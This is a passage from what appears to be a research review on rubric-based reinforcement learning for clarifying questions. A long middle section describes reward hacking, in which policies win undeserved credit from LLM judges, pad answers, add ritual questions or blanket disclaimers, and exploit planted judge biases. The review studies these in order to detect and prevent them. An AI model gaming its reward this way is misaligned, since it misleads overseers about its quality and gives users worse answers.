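- **Full answer:** gives the dose for a six-year-old without saying so, the time between doses, the daily limit, the signs that need urgent care, and advice on fluids and rest.
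- **Question:** "How old is she, and roughly what does she weigh?"
- **Partial answer with a question:** gives the time between doses, the daily limit and the signs that need urgent care, says that the dose depends on her weight, and asks for it.

| Criterion | Points | Full answer | Question | Partial answer with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific dose | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| States the time between doses and the daily limit | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
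| Lists signs that need urgent care | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Advises on fluids and rest | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for her age or weight | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

If these three responses formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about +0.93, −1.39 and +0.46. Training would therefore reinforce the full answer most, although the dose it recommends is several times too high if the daughter is a baby. No criterion is worth more points than asking, but a response that only asks a question can't earn any of the other 15 points.

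Giving more points for asking would not solve the problem, because the full answer could end with "How old is she?" and earn those points too. With that question added, it would already score 20 out of 20 under this rubric. The next table includes that response and shows the effect of three changes, each added to the ones above it.

| Rubric | Full answer | Full answer with a question | Question | Partial answer with a question |
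|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Dose criterion applies only if her age or weight is known | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| 8 points off for a dose based on an unstated age or weight | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Any such dose caps the reward at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The first change makes a criterion depend on whether information is missing. It removes the dose criterion from this rubric, leaving 15 available points. If the parent had said that the girl weighs 20 kilograms, the dose criterion would return, the criterion for asking should be removed, and the model should lose points for asking her weight again. Otherwise the model could learn to question every parent. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software tasks, warns that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result. An evaluation also needs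 both complete and under-specified requests. On a test that mixed the two, *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that asked about equally often when information was missing could differ substantially in how well they judged whether to ask.

The rubric also needs to define what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts an explicit request to the user for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission that the task needs. It excludes rhetorical questions, expressions of doubt without a request, and optional follow-ups unrelated to the current task. Because this definition includes approval, the same kind of criterion can cover decisions that are the user's to make, such as whether a coding assistant should delete old log files. But a request counts even if the assistant continues without waiting for a reply, so the rubric should also deduct points for acting on a guess.

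The evidence on whether such deductions help in practice is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their HealthBench training rubrics and got the same score, 37.2%. They suggest this is because models are poor at anticipating the mistakes that matter. Inconsistent wording is another possible reason. They say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that meeting one earns points, but the published bicarbonate pitfall describes the mistake itself, which is failing to mention the risk. If items like that had a positive weight in training, the model was rewarded for making the mistake.

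Wang and colleagues found negative criteria more useful. Rubrics from GPT-5-Chat, which tended not to list dangerous mistakes, led to a score of 12.3, compared with 20.2 for rubrics from DeepSeek-R1. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative criteria. Wang and colleagues' instructions require a negative criterion to describe an observable mistake and forbid phrases such as "fails to". For the parent's request, "gives a dose without knowing the child's age or weight" would be easier to check than "fails to consider the child's circumstances".

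A deduction can still be too small, because points for unrelated content can offset a serious mistake in the weighted sum. In the third row of the table, the full answer with a question invents a dose but still scores 0.47, more than the bare question. Adding more criteria about fluids, clothing and thermometers would make the deduction matter even less. The cap prevents this by limiting the total score, whatever else the response contains. *When and What to Ask* (2026) goes further and applies a fixed penalty for answering before asking.

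If every rollout in a group invents a dose and reaches the cap, the model learns nothing from that group. As with abstention, a model that almost never asks may need worked examples of asking before a rubric can reinforce asking.

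## How models exploit rubrics and the judges that apply them

The worked example in the previous section assumed a judge that grades every criterion correctly. In real training, a policy can raise its rubric reward in two ways without giving better answers. The judge may credit something the response doesn't do, such as accepting "Let me know if you have any concerns" as a request for the child's weight. Or the judge may grade every criterion correctly while the response gets worse in a way the rubric omits, for example by burying the question about weight under two pages of advice. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem, because the rubric would still reward the response with the buried question.

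*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately. The paper comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

### Undeserved credit

Qwen 2.5 7B was trained with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

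When grading the untrained model's responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it tended to give too much credit. In science, it wrongly credited 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

To see what a policy gains from such generosity, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that have just begun to earn credit. Let N be 1 if the training judge credits a criterion at checkpoint t but did not credit it at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members say that the response fails the criterion, and 0 otherwise. With w as the criterion's weight, and sums over every criterion of 300 test prompts,

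$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

If newly credited criteria carry 100 points in total and the panel unanimously rejects 39 points' worth, the rate is 39%.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The larger 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5 also started near 39% in medicine with the weak judge and climbed by about 25 points.

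The rate can rise because false credits become more common, or because real improvements run out and false credits make up a larger share of new credits. The second probably explains part of the rise. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then fell to 36% by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, also rose and then fell, from 21.4% before training to 29.3% at step 200 and 27.7% at step 450. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

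The strong judge's remaining false-credit rate of 15% to 28% is less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds, because they count a credit as false only if every panel member rejects it. But they also compared all the graders with about 3,200 expert judgements in each subject, and GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts as well as the panel members did, so the panel may be wrong to reject some credits. GPT-4o mini scored only 4 to 6 points below GPT-OSS-120B on the same test (by F1, averaged over passes and fails), yet it gave about seven times as many false credits in training. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy when a policy is optimizing against it.

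Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the responses every 20 steps. In medicine, the average score from Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Responses from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science all of them reached the length limit.

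### How a policy finds a judge's weak points

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe the logical slip behind each one. The slips fall into three types that are about equally common. The examples below are illustrations based on the parent's question.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Asks for her weight and explains why it matters | "What does she weigh?" |
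| Treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | States that the dose depends on her weight | "Children need smaller doses than adults." |
| Matches the topic but not the specific point | 29.4% | Asks for her weight | "Has she had a fever before?" |

The grading instructions already told the judge to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it, so a stricter prompt may not help much with compound criteria, but splitting them into single requirements might. Training made the policy better at getting false credits, but the mix of error types stayed almost the same throughout training, for both judges and in both subjects.

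These runs can't show which quirk of the judge a policy discovered first, because a real judge has many. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which the quirk is known. One judge grades each response normally, and a second checks it for a single planted feature. The reward is the normal score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. Wang and colleagues tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two prompt sets, one for instruction following and one from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while its normal score stalled or fell.

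The damage from a planted bias is easy to miss if the trained model is compared only with the starting model. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. With a bonus for blessings it scored 43.2, slightly above the starting score but 4.2 points below the score from unbiased training. With a bonus for self-praise it scored 36.1.

Policies seem to have found the bonus sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers. For the instruction-following runs, Wang and colleagues used the first 60 training steps to calculate the odds of seeing the feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones. This odds ratio was 1.09 for the planted words, which the policy was exploiting by step 116. It was 0.86 for the format, which took until step 301, and 0.53 for self-praise, which took until step 478. Training that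 reinforces good answers also reinforces features that tend to appear in them, which would explain the order, though three runs are little evidence.

If the pattern holds, asking questions is a hard behaviour to reward well. Good responses to under-specified requests often contain questions, so a policy would encounter this correlation early in training and could then learn to ask questions that serve no purpose.

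CHERRL is a tool for studying exploitation and does not prevent it. Its planted features are simpler than most real weaknesses because each adds the same bonus on every prompt. The normal score also comes from a language model judge, which has its own biases.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put each prompt's rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten responses. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those responses, once with the rubric in its instructions (ℓ_with) and once without it (ℓ_without). The gap is the average difference:

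$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative, because responses the policy writes with the rubric in view are less likely when the rubric is removed. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric. Those responses are a good target, since the panel scored even the untrained medical model at 75% with the rubric in its instructions, compared with 25% without it. During training with the weak judge, the panel's score for responses written with the rubric stayed between 75% and 83%.

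In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it never indicated when to stop training.

The gap can reveal false credit but not an incomplete rubric, because it is measured against the rubric. In both runs with a strong judge, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, even though the policy's answers had by then got worse by another measure.

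### A correct judge and an incomplete rubric

The panel of three models compared responses to 500 medical prompts from the untrained model and the final model of the strong-judge run. The panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without a rubric. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

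| Rating without a rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points in the weak-judge run and by 0.95 in the strong-judge run (these figures differ slightly from the table's). In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

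However, the comparison without a rubric is not neutral, because the judges are instructed to score a response that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter response that is fully accurate. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that rubric training produces. Human experts checked the panel's grading of single criteria, but not its choices between whole responses. All three judges gave the lower scores for factual correctness, which are harder to attribute to a preference about style.

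Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria into two classes: presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a heading, and absence-based criteria, which reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. A response that met every presence-based criterion and failed all the others would therefore score about 0.9 on average.

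During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Checkpoints that met more presence-based criteria on a prompt also tended to give longer answers, with more claims in total and more wrong ones. The proportion of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria a checkpoint met, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

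All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues leave the direct test, training on rubrics with more weight on absence-based criteria, to future work. They note that the effects were smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is absence-based and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality didn't see them, so the balance of those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall.

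### Ritual questions, disclaimers and offers of help

Most criteria that reward deference, such as "asks for her age or weight", "recommends seeing a doctor" and "acknowledges uncertainty", are met if the response contains a particular sentence. A policy can add that sentence without changing anything else.

The medical run partly tests this for disclaimers. The policy went from meeting 25.6% of the disclaimer criteria to meeting 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, but its safety rating fell slightly. The rating covers more than disclaimers, and some of the added warnings may well have been useful. Still, if the model recommends a doctor for every complaint, the parent can't tell from its response whether this fever needs one.

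Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure clarifying questions or offers of help, so what follows is an inference from their results. A policy rewarded for asking could learn to guess a dose and add a question, as in the previous section's example, and even a correct judge would credit the question. Similarly, a response could assume the child's weight and then offer, "I can adjust this if you tell me her weight." The offer sounds as though it leaves the matter to the parent, and a judge that matches by topic may count it as a request for her weight.

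GRPO would strongly reinforce such additions. Suppose eight responses give the parent the same dose and the same advice, and one ends with "Feel free to share her age". If the judge counts that sentence as asking for her age, the response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. GRPO's normalization makes these numbers the same whether the criterion is worth one point or ten, so even a minor criterion can train the model to add a formulaic sentence when the responses are otherwise alike.

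An evaluator should be able to detect a ritual question by adding the missing fact to the request and checking whether the model still asks for it. For disclaimers, the evaluator could compare how often they appear in responses to harmless and serious complaints. A rubric can include both checks as deductions, but these would be absence-based criteria, which make up a small part of the rubrics in this study.

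### Making false credit rarer

One remedy is to have the judge grade fewer criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that answers questions about images, and use a judge only for criteria that a program can't check. For criteria that a program can check, such as whether the response gives the right time or number, a language model copies the relevant value from the response and the program compares it with the target. The copying model isn't shown the target, because it might copy that instead. Neither it nor the judge is shown the image, because they might work out an answer that the response failed to give. Criteria are also either essential or additional, and failing any essential one sets the whole reward to 0, so extra content can't make up for the failure.

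The experiments include an answer-only baseline, which is rare in work on rubrics. Across 15 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 73.5% before training. Depending on the training data, it reached 76.4% to 77.4% with rewards for correct answers only and 77.7% to 78.2% with the rubric method, which was ahead by 0.8 to 1.7 points each time. So the extra criteria cost no correct answers on average, at least on these tasks. (For both methods, Yu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks.)

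The programs protected modestly against exploitation. On responses written to fool the grader, they lowered the rate of undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0%. For criteria that a program checked, the rate was still 21.4%, because the program depends on a language model to read the response. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% with or without the programs.

A similar arrangement might catch some ritual questions. Datasets such as ACA-RL's already record which fact is missing, so the copying model could list the facts a response asks for, and a program could check that list for the missing one. "Do you have any other details?" would then earn no credit. A response that guessed a dose and then asked about her weight would still pass, unless another criterion checked for the guess.

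Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count but leaves the judge unchanged. At every training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues remove a random share f of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares their scores with one another. The method is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from raising the reward whenever that criterion is removed, while a response that is better in many respects still scores higher.

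If each criterion drops out independently, a response's lead over its group shrinks on average to (1 − f) of its size, with a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where δ_k is the lead on criterion k. Take f = 0.5 and criteria worth one point each. A lead on a single criterion averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas a lead on ten criteria averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The signal for the one-criterion trick is therefore much noisier. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation and don't claim to have shown that it is why the method works.

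The table gives the stronger judge's scores on the outside benchmarks (HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science), in per cent, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
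| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one dropout setting in the table, the 4B model in medicine at 50% dropout. It scored 26.2% the first time and 23.1% the second, and the second score is no better than training without dropout. The medical gains are all small enough to be due to chance. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing.

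Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The 8B science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 21.5 points without it. In medicine, the peak scores with and without dropout were nearly equal, at 31.5% and 31.2%, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained almost nothing from dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

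A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, because a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same trick. At a 50% dropout rate, two near-duplicates are both removed a quarter of the time if they are dropped independently, and half the time if they form a block. Yang and colleagues report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout was about a point behind.

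Weak evidence suggests that dropout preserves deference. On HealthBench-Hard's context-awareness criteria, which include asking for missing information, the 8B model met 44.0% with 50% dropout and 31.3% without. The 4B model's results barely differed, at 34.5% with dropout and 34.0% without.

Randomly dropping criteria could also do harm. If a rubric deducts points for inventing a dose, dropout removes that penalty in some training steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout, but have not tried it. Dropout also cannot make up for criteria missing from the full rubric.

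### Repairing the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor*, by a different team, Yang and colleagues, targets missing criteria. As the previous section described, one model attacks a rubric with a bad response that earns full marks, and another revises the rubric in reply. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia therefore gets full marks until the revision adds a check that catches the error.

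An attack counts only if a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. For a repair to be accepted, the bad response must then lose points and a reviewer must find the other criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and ends early if several rounds in a row produce no accepted repair.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, counting how often the rubric gave that one the higher score. The repaired rubrics were right 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a bad response. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

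They then trained three small models on 2,000 prompts with each method's rubrics. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that corrected for length or style. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best competing method had a slightly higher uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% against 39.6%) but a lower one after correction for length (31.9% against 33.6%). Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The evidence is indirect because they did not track an exploitation rate, or anything similar, during training.

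The repairs also cover only the weaknesses that the attacker finds. A policy in training samples many thousands of responses and may find a weakness that seven attempts missed. The same language model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect that it doesn't recognize will pass every stage. For a rubric on deference, a developer could have the attacker write responses that ask a pointless question or attach a warning to everything. It is doubtful that the repairs would hold, because the confirming judge has to decide from a single response whether a question is pointless, before any user has answered it.

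## Rewarding useful questions during a conversation

A question's value becomes clear only after the user replies, and sometimes only after the final answer. Training on conversations supplies that evidence, because a simulated user (a language model that plays the user) replies to each question. But it also creates the problem of working out which turn earned the reward, which researchers call turn-level credit assignment. Suppose a model asks the feverish child's parent "Is she sleeping well?", then "What does she weigh?", and then gives the right dose. GRPO gives every token in the conversation the same advantage, so training reinforces the useless question as strongly as the useful one. If the model makes an arithmetic mistake and gets the dose wrong, training discourages both questions.

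### The value of a question

Decision theory has a standard for what a question should earn. Its value of information is how much the reply should improve the best available response. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define it as

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

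Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's reply, and U(y) is the value of response y to the user. The first term is the expected value of the best response after the reply, and the second is the value of the best response without the reply.

Suppose the parent wants the dose in millilitres, which depends on the child's weight and the strength of the syrup. The weight and strength each have two equally likely values, and each of the four combinations needs a different dose. A right dose scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a guess scores 0.25 on average. Learning one fact raises this to 0.5, and learning both raises it to 1. If each question lowers the score by 0.1 to account for the user's time and patience, asking both gives 0.8. A question about the syrup's flavour can't change the dose, so its value is 0 and asking it lowers the score by 0.1.

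If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, asking one leaves 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is worse than guessing, but asking two leaves 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is better. Rewarding the first question only for its immediate benefit would therefore teach the model to guess. M R and colleagues note that a question can be useful mainly because its answer makes a later question useful.

These probabilities aren't available to a deployed model. But during training, the developer usually knows the missing facts, having removed them deliberately. Researchers have used this knowledge to score questions in several ways.

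### Replies that reveal hidden facts

The simplest score checks whether the reply to the model's question contains anything the model had not been told. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the Huang group that built the incomplete maths problems) used writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields, such as planning maths lessons for young children. The model sees the objective and the input material, but only the simulated user sees the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document.

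For each question q_t, the simulated user lists the hidden sentences A(q_t) that it would draw on in its reply. The reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } A(q_t) \text{ contains at least one hidden sentence}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After up to five questions, GPT-4o writes the document from the conversation, and a judge measures the share of requirements the document meets. Because GPT-4o always writes the document, differences in this score reflect the questions. When Qwen 2.5 7B asked the questions, the score was 0.50 before training and 0.65 after. Training Qwen to imitate synthetic conversations instead lowered the score to 0.46. When GPT-4o asked the questions, the score was 0.51.

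Three annotators also compared the trained model with o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time. For outlines of the finished document, they preferred the trained model's 50% of the time and o3-mini's 22%. (The paper's headline figures of 42% and 28% are the differences between these percentages.) However, the annotators rated the questions on how inspiring they would be in a brainstorming session, not on whether they would recover missing facts.

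The model earns the same reward for asking about a trivial hidden sentence as for asking about an essential one. There is no penalty per question, and the formula would reward the model again for asking about a sentence that an earlier reply had already revealed. Every training task also had hidden information, so the model got no practice recognizing requests that need no questions.

### A checklist of missing points

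*When and What to Ask*, which also introduces a benchmark called AskBench, trains the model with more specific targets for what to ask. A language model takes a question with a known answer, removes or blurs important details, and lists what it changed. After each turn, a judge decides whether the model being trained has asked or answered, and which of the listed points its latest question covers.

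| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks, but covers no listed point | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the points | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of the points | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Still asks | −2.0 |

If the list for the parent's request contains the child's weight and the syrup's strength, the model can ask about both at once or one at a time:

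| Turn | Both at once | Reward | One at a time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What does she weigh, and how strong is the syrup?" | 1.0 | "What does she weigh?" | 0.8 |
| 2 | Correct dose | 1.0 | "How strong is the syrup?" | 0.8 |
| 3 | | | Correct dose | 1.0 |
| Sum | | 2.0 | | 2.6 |
| Mean | | 1.0 | | 0.87 |

Whether spreading the questions out earns more reward therefore depends on how training combines the turn rewards, which is missing from the paper's description of its method. The stated reward range of −2 to 1 fits single turns or their mean, but not their sum. With a sum, repeating questions would earn even more than spreading them out, because the formula depends only on the latest question. Asking for both facts twice and then answering would total 3.0. With a mean, the repetition would not lower the reward.

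The table above assumes that the "last turn" is the one in which the model answers. If it is instead the last turn that the budget allows, a model that learns everything in the first of three turns and answers in the second loses 2 points for answering early.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B on this reward and tested it on 400 under-specified questions, with up to three turns for each. Accuracy rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. The share of answers the model gave only after the user had supplied every listed point rose from 21.4% to 67.9%. The trained model seldom asked anything after it had every point (3.0% of conversations, compared with 0.3% before training), but this measure doesn't detect questions spread over more turns than necessary.

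*When and What to Ask* reports that accuracy gains track the share of points resolved, but some of its results don't fit that pattern. A second model, trained to correct false claims in users' questions, obtained every missing point in 80.7% of cases but was no more accurate, at 61.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every point in only 12.4% of cases and still answered 56.7% correctly. Many of the removed details evidently weren't needed or were easy to guess.

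The results on complete questions are surprisingly good. The model trained on missing information improved from 76.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 65.3% to 93.6% on MedQA. The model trained on false claims reached 99.2% on MedQA, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Learning to ask questions is unlikely to give a 7B model that much medical knowledge. The same language model supplied the training rewards and graded these answers. The policy may have learned to produce answers that this grader marks as correct, or the training questions may have overlapped with the test. There is no answer-only baseline that could help separate these explanations.

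The training conversations all started from questions with missing or misleading information, and the trained models asked too many questions when nothing was missing. On clearly specified tasks from IN3, a set of user instructions, untrained Qwen always responded without asking a question, but after training on missing information it did so only 62.5% of the time. The reported percentages fit a sample of only eight clear tasks, so the trained model may have asked needless questions on three of them.

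### Making the correct answer more likely

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, do without a list of missing points. Their method, CIGAsk, measures whether the user's reply helps a frozen model predict the correct answer. One of their examples asks for a company's operating loss carryforward when the accompanying table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The score for a question at turn t, called the Counterfactual Information Gain, is

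$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_{\le t}\setminus u_t)$$

P_ref is the probability that the frozen model gives to the correct answer y*. The first term uses the conversation through the reply u_t, and the second uses the same conversation without that reply. Suppose the model asks which year the user means, and the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.4 to 0.8. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69, and multiplying by a weight of 0.3 gives a reward of about 0.21. Asking "Could you provide more context?" gains almost nothing if the user just repeats the request. Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 before weighting it.

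This score also solves part of the credit problem, because a useful question can get more credit than a useless one in the same successful conversation. CIGAsk computes one advantage from the end of the conversation and applies it to every token, as in GRPO. It computes a second advantage by comparing the information gains of all the questions in the group, and applies it only where the model asks a question.

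Because the second advantage is relative, an average question gets no encouragement from it. It teaches the model to ask better questions, but gives little reason to ask rather than answer. A separate bonus at the end of the conversation supplies that, using labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear:

| Question | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
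| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues tested each part on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. The answer scores below, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer. The first row is an answer-only baseline that could still ask questions.

| Reward for Qwen 2.5 7B | Answer score | Score after asking | Asked if ambiguous (%) | Asked if clear (%) |
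|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Answers and information gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Answers and bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| All three | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

The full method scored 11.2 points higher than the answer-only baseline, even though the model asked far more questions. But asking more questions can't explain every difference in the table. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so the version with information gain alone asked in about 6% of conversations, compared with 4% for the baseline. Asking in two more conversations out of a hundred can't raise the average by more than 5 points. Each row is a single training run, so chance may explain some of the gap.

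In about three in five of the conversations where the full method asked for clarification, it didn't need to, because clear questions are so common in this dataset. The rate of needless requests may depend on the starting model. Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same recipe, asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones, and its answer score was 77.4.

To check the effect on ordinary questions, Li and colleagues made the model answer 500 questions directly from each of two factual benchmarks. It scored 56.2 on TriviaQA and 25.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 54.0 and 25.1 for untrained Qwen. When it was free to ask questions, it did so on 5.6% of the TriviaQA items and 9.4% of the Natural Questions items. These results rule out a large loss relative to untrained Qwen, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with answer-only training on these benchmarks.

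The model that measures information gain has to stay fixed. If the policy being trained measures its own gains, the scoring rule changes with each update. When Li and colleagues did this, the answer score on PACIFIC fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and the model asked for clarification on only 23.3% of ambiguous questions.

### Relevant questions that a user can answer

Even a question about exactly the right fact is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, include this in a reward for questions about software bugs. Their model, CLARITI, reads a bug report with some information removed and writes a list of questions. During evaluation, a simulated user answers them once from the full report, and a separate coding agent attempts the repair. Running that agent for every training rollout would cost too much, so the reward scores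 the questions alone:

$$r = \tfrac14\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The first part is the share of questions in the list that the shortened report doesn't already answer. The second is the share that don't closely resemble others in the same list or in lists for other reports, and the third is the share that the full report answers. The fourth is the average weight of the questions' categories. To set the weights, the researchers ran the coding agent on 700 shortened reports and estimated how much each category of information contributed to success. Error information got the highest weight (0.340), followed by implementation details (0.184), software versions (0.163), steps to reproduce the bug (0.143), expected behaviour (0.105) and external references (0.065). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order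 is uncertain.

The checks run in sequence, and a list that fails any of them gets no reward. Without the first check, a model told that a build fails with exit code 1 could ask what exit code the build returns. The user could answer, but the agent would learn nothing.

The researchers trained an 8B model on example questions, then applied GRPO. They tested it on 250 shortened reports from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

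| Source of questions | Bugs fixed (%) | Questions per report | Answerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 0.369 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 0.373 |
| CLARITI, example questions only | 24.2 | 1.5 | 0.382 |
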